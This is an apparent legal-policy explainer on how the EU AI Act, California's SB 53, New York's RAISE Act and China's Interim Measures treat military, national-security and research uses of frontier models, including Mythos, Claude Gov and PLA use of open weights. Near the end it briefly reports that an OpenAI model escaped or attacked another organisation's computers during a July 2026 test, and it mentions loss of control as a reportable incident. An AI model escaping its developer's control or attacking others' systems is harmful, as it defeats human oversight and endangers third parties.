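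CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* considers another case, in which someone outside Europe uses a model blocked in the EU to hack systems there. The law firm thinks it is unclear whether the rule on output used in the EU would apply. It also suggests Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though CMS thinks Glasswing probably wasn't such testing. But the partners were looking for flaws in software that people already used, which looks more like ordinary use of the model than research on it.

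The AI Office may also have legal ways to gain some oversight of a model before it reaches the market, as Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos* argues. The argument is strongest if the developer plans an EU release, because the duty to notify the Commission can then apply early.

The Commission asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos before the legal question was settled. It tried for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. In May, Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, as LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. AI Office director Lucilla Sioli told members of the European Parliament that Anthropic would then have to answer to her office to operate in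 the EU.

By June, Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and in September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The offer came about two months before the Commission could legally demand access, so ENISA's tests don't show that the Commission could have forced Anthropic to share a model it had kept out of the EU.

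## What do the military, national-security and research exemptions leave out?

The EU AI Act excludes much research and AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. Its military exclusion mentions systems but not models, so a developer that sells one general-purpose model to both businesses and armed forces still has duties under the Act for that model. California's SB 53 has no general exemption for military work or research, but it doesn't apply where it conflicts with a federal contract or federal law. China's Interim Measures exclude research that doesn't involve offering services to the public, and they don't mention the armed forces.

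### The EU's military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems to the extent that someone supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, including private contractors as well as armies. It also covers a system kept outside the EU if people in the EU use its output only for those purposes. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no change to Article 2(3) from the Digital Omnibus.

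Whether the Act applies depends on the purpose of each supply or use, as *Recital 24* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains. If an army buys an ordinary translation tool, its military use of the tool is outside the Act, but the company that sells the tool to civilians must still comply. If the army lends a surveillance system to the police, even temporarily, the system comes under the Act, and whoever uses it for police work must make sure it complies. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* is misleading when it describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military purposes, because the Act also exempts an army's use of a system designed for civilians.

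The EU AI Act does not exclude police work or public security, so the reach of its national-security exclusion depends on how national security is defined. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* adopt the EU Court of Justice's definition, which covers activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism, but not road safety or the running of the courts. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission wants the exclusions to be read narrowly.

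Plixavra Vogiatzoglou doubts that national security can be kept separate from public security. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), she points out that the EU Court of Justice defines the two in similar terms and that intelligence agencies increasingly work with the police. She also argues that the exclusion may conflict with *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), in which the Court limited the national-security exception to purely governmental activities. That ruling may not apply to the AI Act, because the Court was interpreting a privacy directive that excluded "activities of the State", while the AI Act's drafters expressly extended the exclusion to private companies.

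#### Systems and models

The research exclusions in Article 2 mention both systems and models, which suggests that the drafters left models out of Article 2(3) on purpose, or at least knew how to include them. If a developer sells a model to both civilians and armed forces, its duties fairly clearly still apply, because the civilian sales put the model on the EU market and nothing in Article 2(3) removes those duties when armed forces also use the model.

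It is harder to tell whether the EU AI Act covers a model that a developer supplies only to an EU country's armed forces. Read literally, Article 2(3) excludes the weapon or planning system but not the model inside it. On that reading, and because the sale is commercial, the developer might have to give the AI Office documents about a military secret.

The developer could answer that Article 2(3) also preserves member states' powers over national security, in a sentence that isn't limited to systems. A court would probably accept this argument, at least if complying would expose the ministry's secrets. But the sentence protects only member states' powers, so it would be less help to a developer supplying American forces based in Germany.

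### The EU's research exclusions

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A company can rely on this exclusion while developing a commercial product, but only until it releases the product. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

The exemption in Article 2(6) can last much longer. It covers systems and models built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Recital 25, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the exemption is meant to respect freedom of science. It adds that other AI systems remain subject to the Act when people use them for research, so OpenAI's ChatGPT isn't exempt just because biologists use it.

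"Sole purpose" is a strict condition for a general-purpose model. A frontier developer might claim that an internal model used only for AI research meets it, but the claim would fail if staff also used the model to write code for a product. Even without such use, the claim would be doubtful, because the recital treats "product-oriented" research separately and exempts it only until release. The Act also defines "putting into service" only for systems, so it's unclear when a research model has been put into service.

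### What SB 53 leaves to the federal government

SB 53 applies to a developer's military work unless one of several narrower provisions prevents it. Under the enacted text on AGORA, "catastrophic risk" does not include a risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US military lawfully used a frontier model in a cyberattack that killed 60 people, the developer's safety framework wouldn't have to address that risk.

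The exclusion covers only lawful activity by the federal government. The act still covers the risk that a model built for the Pentagon escapes its developer's control, as well as risks from unlawful federal activity and from use by the British army or the California police. A developer may also have to report some accidents during lawful federal use, because one type of critical safety incident is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, and this doesn't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

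#### Federal contracts

SB 53 doesn't apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The act doesn't define "strictly", but the natural reading is that a strict conflict exists when the developer can't obey both the act and the contract. A contract that forbade a developer to reveal a model's existence would excuse it from publishing a transparency report about that model, but not from its duties for other models.

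The clause doesn't require the contract to predate the duty, so an agency and a developer could agree on secrecy terms that exempt the developer from part of the act, and California might not find out. But the clause covers only contracts between the agency and the developer. In 2024 Anthropic began supplying Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. If an agency's contract is with Palantir, its secrecy terms fall outside the clause's literal wording, and the developer would need another ground for exemption.

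#### Federal law and secrecy

Federal law may provide that other ground. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, as the US Constitution requires. Congress does not appear to have passed a general law overriding state frontier AI rules, and Cooley noted in March 2026 that California's and New York's laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act. Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, expected the federal task force to argue that existing federal rules already preempt New York's act, in litigation that would probably take years. Even without such a ruling, federal secrecy laws would stop a developer from giving classified details to state officials without authorisation.

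SB 53 also lets a developer redact published documents to protect US national security or to comply with federal law. The developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. This permission does not cover the confidential summaries of internal risks that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, so a developer that wanted to leave secret material out of them would have to rely on federal law or its contract.

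### Universities in California and New York

SB 53 doesn't exempt universities. This is a little surprising, because the same act plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, preferably within the University of California, to give researchers more computing power. The legislature may have assumed that no university would use close to 10^26 operations to train a model.

New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the act in 2026, keeps that exemption. It also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium of the state government and universities.

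The amendments seem to have widened the exemption. According to Loring, a university lost its protection under the original act if it later transferred its intellectual property to a commercial entity. The new bill's exemption has no such condition. A company that bought a university's model and kept training it could still become a frontier developer, but the university would have less reason to worry about the sale.

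New York's exemption covers only New York institutions, so Stanford couldn't claim it if it trained a frontier model that people ran in New York. New York also defines a "person" as a nongovernmental body, so federal agencies that train their own models don't count as frontier developers.

### China's armed forces

The Interim Measures cover only services for the mainland public, so a Beijing university or a military institute can train a very large model without a filing. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) say in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* that this limit greatly reduces the compliance burden while a company is still developing a model. The Measures don't single out the military, but they don't cover an army's internal use of a model because that isn't a service to the public.

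Other Chinese laws give the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the power to make regulations for the armed forces. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law leave the rules for military networks and data to the commission. Any detailed rules on the PLA's use of language models would therefore probably come from the commission, which doesn't have to publish them. In a 2021 position paper submitted to the United Nations, China called for human control over weapons and caution in military AI, but the paper doesn't bind the PLA or its suppliers.

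There is some public evidence that the PLA uses commercial models. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had found a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year mentioning DeepSeek, and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. The notices show what military units wanted to buy, which is weaker evidence than a working system. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's technology. In June 2025 an anonymous senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping Chinese military and intelligence operations. Since DeepSeek publishes its weights, the PLA could use its models without the company's help.

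The same is true of American weights. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but Meta had no practical way to stop it.

### Three cases

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version built only for classified US work | Outside if nobody supplies it in the EU | Covered above 10^26 operations, with secret details left out | Outside |
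| Commercial model also used by a defence ministry | Model covered, ministry's own use outside | Covered above 10^26 operations | Covered if the developer also serves the mainland public |
| University model above the thresholds | Outside while it serves only research | Probably covered | Outside until it serves the mainland public |

#### A version built for classified American work

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national-security agencies that work in classified settings. A San Francisco developer could make a similar version of a model that it already sells and that exceeds SB 53's compute threshold.

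Giving an agency access to the version counts as deploying it, because the agency is a third party. If the version is a substantial modification, the developer must provide a transparency report. The required contents are fairly harmless, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and the developer could redact anything secret. Only a contract or federal law that forbade any mention of the version would remove this duty. The developer's safety framework would still have to cover the version, except for risks from lawful federal use.

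An employee who thought the version was dangerous would still have SB 53's whistleblower protections. The act protects reports to a federal authority as well as to California's Attorney General, and it would be much safer to report classified information to the federal authority.

The classified version is not supplied in the EU, but the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training as work on the same model. If the commercial version is sold in the EU, the AI Office could in theory treat the classified version as part of the same model and ask about it. The developer would have strong grounds to refuse, since it never supplied that version in the EU and American law would prohibit disclosure.

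#### A commercial model that a defence ministry also uses

France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026. If Mistral offers the ministry the same model that it sells to banks, Mistral still has its usual duties under the EU AI Act, including a risk assessment if the model has systemic risk. The Act does not cover a ministry planning tool built on that model, or a tool that Mistral builds only for the ministry.

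It is less clear whether Mistral's risk assessment must consider how the ministry uses the model. The duty covers the model's systemic risks in general, which could include its use in warfare. But assessing a ministry's actual operations would come close to supervising them, which Article 2(3) is meant to prevent. Mistral could reasonably assess dangerous abilities, such as hacking, without examining how the French army uses them.

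SB 53 treats the US military differently from foreign militaries. If OpenAI sold a frontier model to both the Pentagon and the German defence ministry, risks from the Pentagon's lawful activity wouldn't count as catastrophic risks, but the same risks from the German ministry's activity would. The drafters were probably trying to avoid a conflict with Washington rather than to scrutinise allied armies more closely than their own.

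#### A university that trains a very large model

All twelve developers on Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP were companies, so this case is hypothetical. The nearest real example may be Apertus, an open model that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Its published size and training data imply about 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Its developers said they had taken the AI Act's transparency duties into account, so they evidently didn't assume that universities were exempt.

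Suppose a university in Munich trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Article 2(8) exempts the training, and Article 2(6) could exempt the finished model while only researchers use it for research. If the university publishes the weights under a licence that allows any use, it can hardly claim that research is the model's sole purpose. It could still argue that it hasn't placed the model on the market, because it has no commercial activity. That argument would fail if the university sold access or licensed the model to a spin-off company for profit.

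A private university in California would be worse off, because SB 53 covers any "person" who trains a model above the threshold. A large university's gross revenue can easily exceed $500 million once tuition, grants and hospital income are counted, so Stanford could become a large frontier developer with the same duties as OpenAI. The University of California might not be covered, because it is a public body and California courts often read "person" in a statute to exclude state agencies.

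Stanford could let another laboratory evaluate the model without "deploying" it, but giving it to chemists for their own experiments would be deployment.

### Do the exemptions leave out the most dangerous uses?

The main argument for the EU's military exclusion is that the EU lacks the authority to regulate there, because its treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. According to Recital 24, international law is also the better framework for lethal force. Secrecy is another reason, since a regulator that collected documents about every military system would become a target for spies. California has even less authority over the US military than the EU has over its member states' militaries.

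Critics reply that these are the uses in which an AI system can do the most harm. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) says the exclusion of purely military AI can greatly increase geopolitical risks. It says military rules are unlikely to be added to the AI Act and proposes a separate European agreement that uses the Act's approach to risk.

The military exemption may also affect civilians, because military systems can later enter civilian use. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi, who thinks checking a system at that point is too late because regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data and trained the models. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards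 that are "de facto mandatory". Those standards offer some protection, but the army that wants the system usually sets them, and outsiders seldom see the results.

Much of the movement of frontier models goes the other way, from civilian products to military use. *Mind the Gap* (2024) warns that commercial models trained on personal data can carry that information into military surveillance and targeting, and it suggests that militaries may need to keep their systems separate from commercial models. But separation would weaken oversight, because a model built only for an army may lack the public safety report and AI Act duties that come with a model shared with civilian customers.

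Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will find it profitable to build systems purely for national security, but Claude Gov is a sign that the American market, at least, is large enough for separate versions. Vogiatzoglou also points out that data protection and human-rights law can still apply when the AI Act doesn't, particularly if a private company collected the data.

These laws barely address whether an army should let a model choose targets. For now, that depends on military rules, international law and sometimes the developer's own terms. Besliu reported in March 2026 that Anthropic was resisting Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to refuse, and another developer could lawfully have agreed.

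The objection to the research exemptions is weaker. Article 2(8) lets companies experiment before they know whether they have a product, and it would be hard to do science under rules written for products on sale. But a very capable model can escape or attack another organisation's computers during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, whatever its developer plans to do with it later. A narrower exemption could spare small experiments the paperwork and still require security and incident reports for the largest training runs. SB 53 comes closer to that than EU law does, because its duties don't depend on whether the developer calls its work research.
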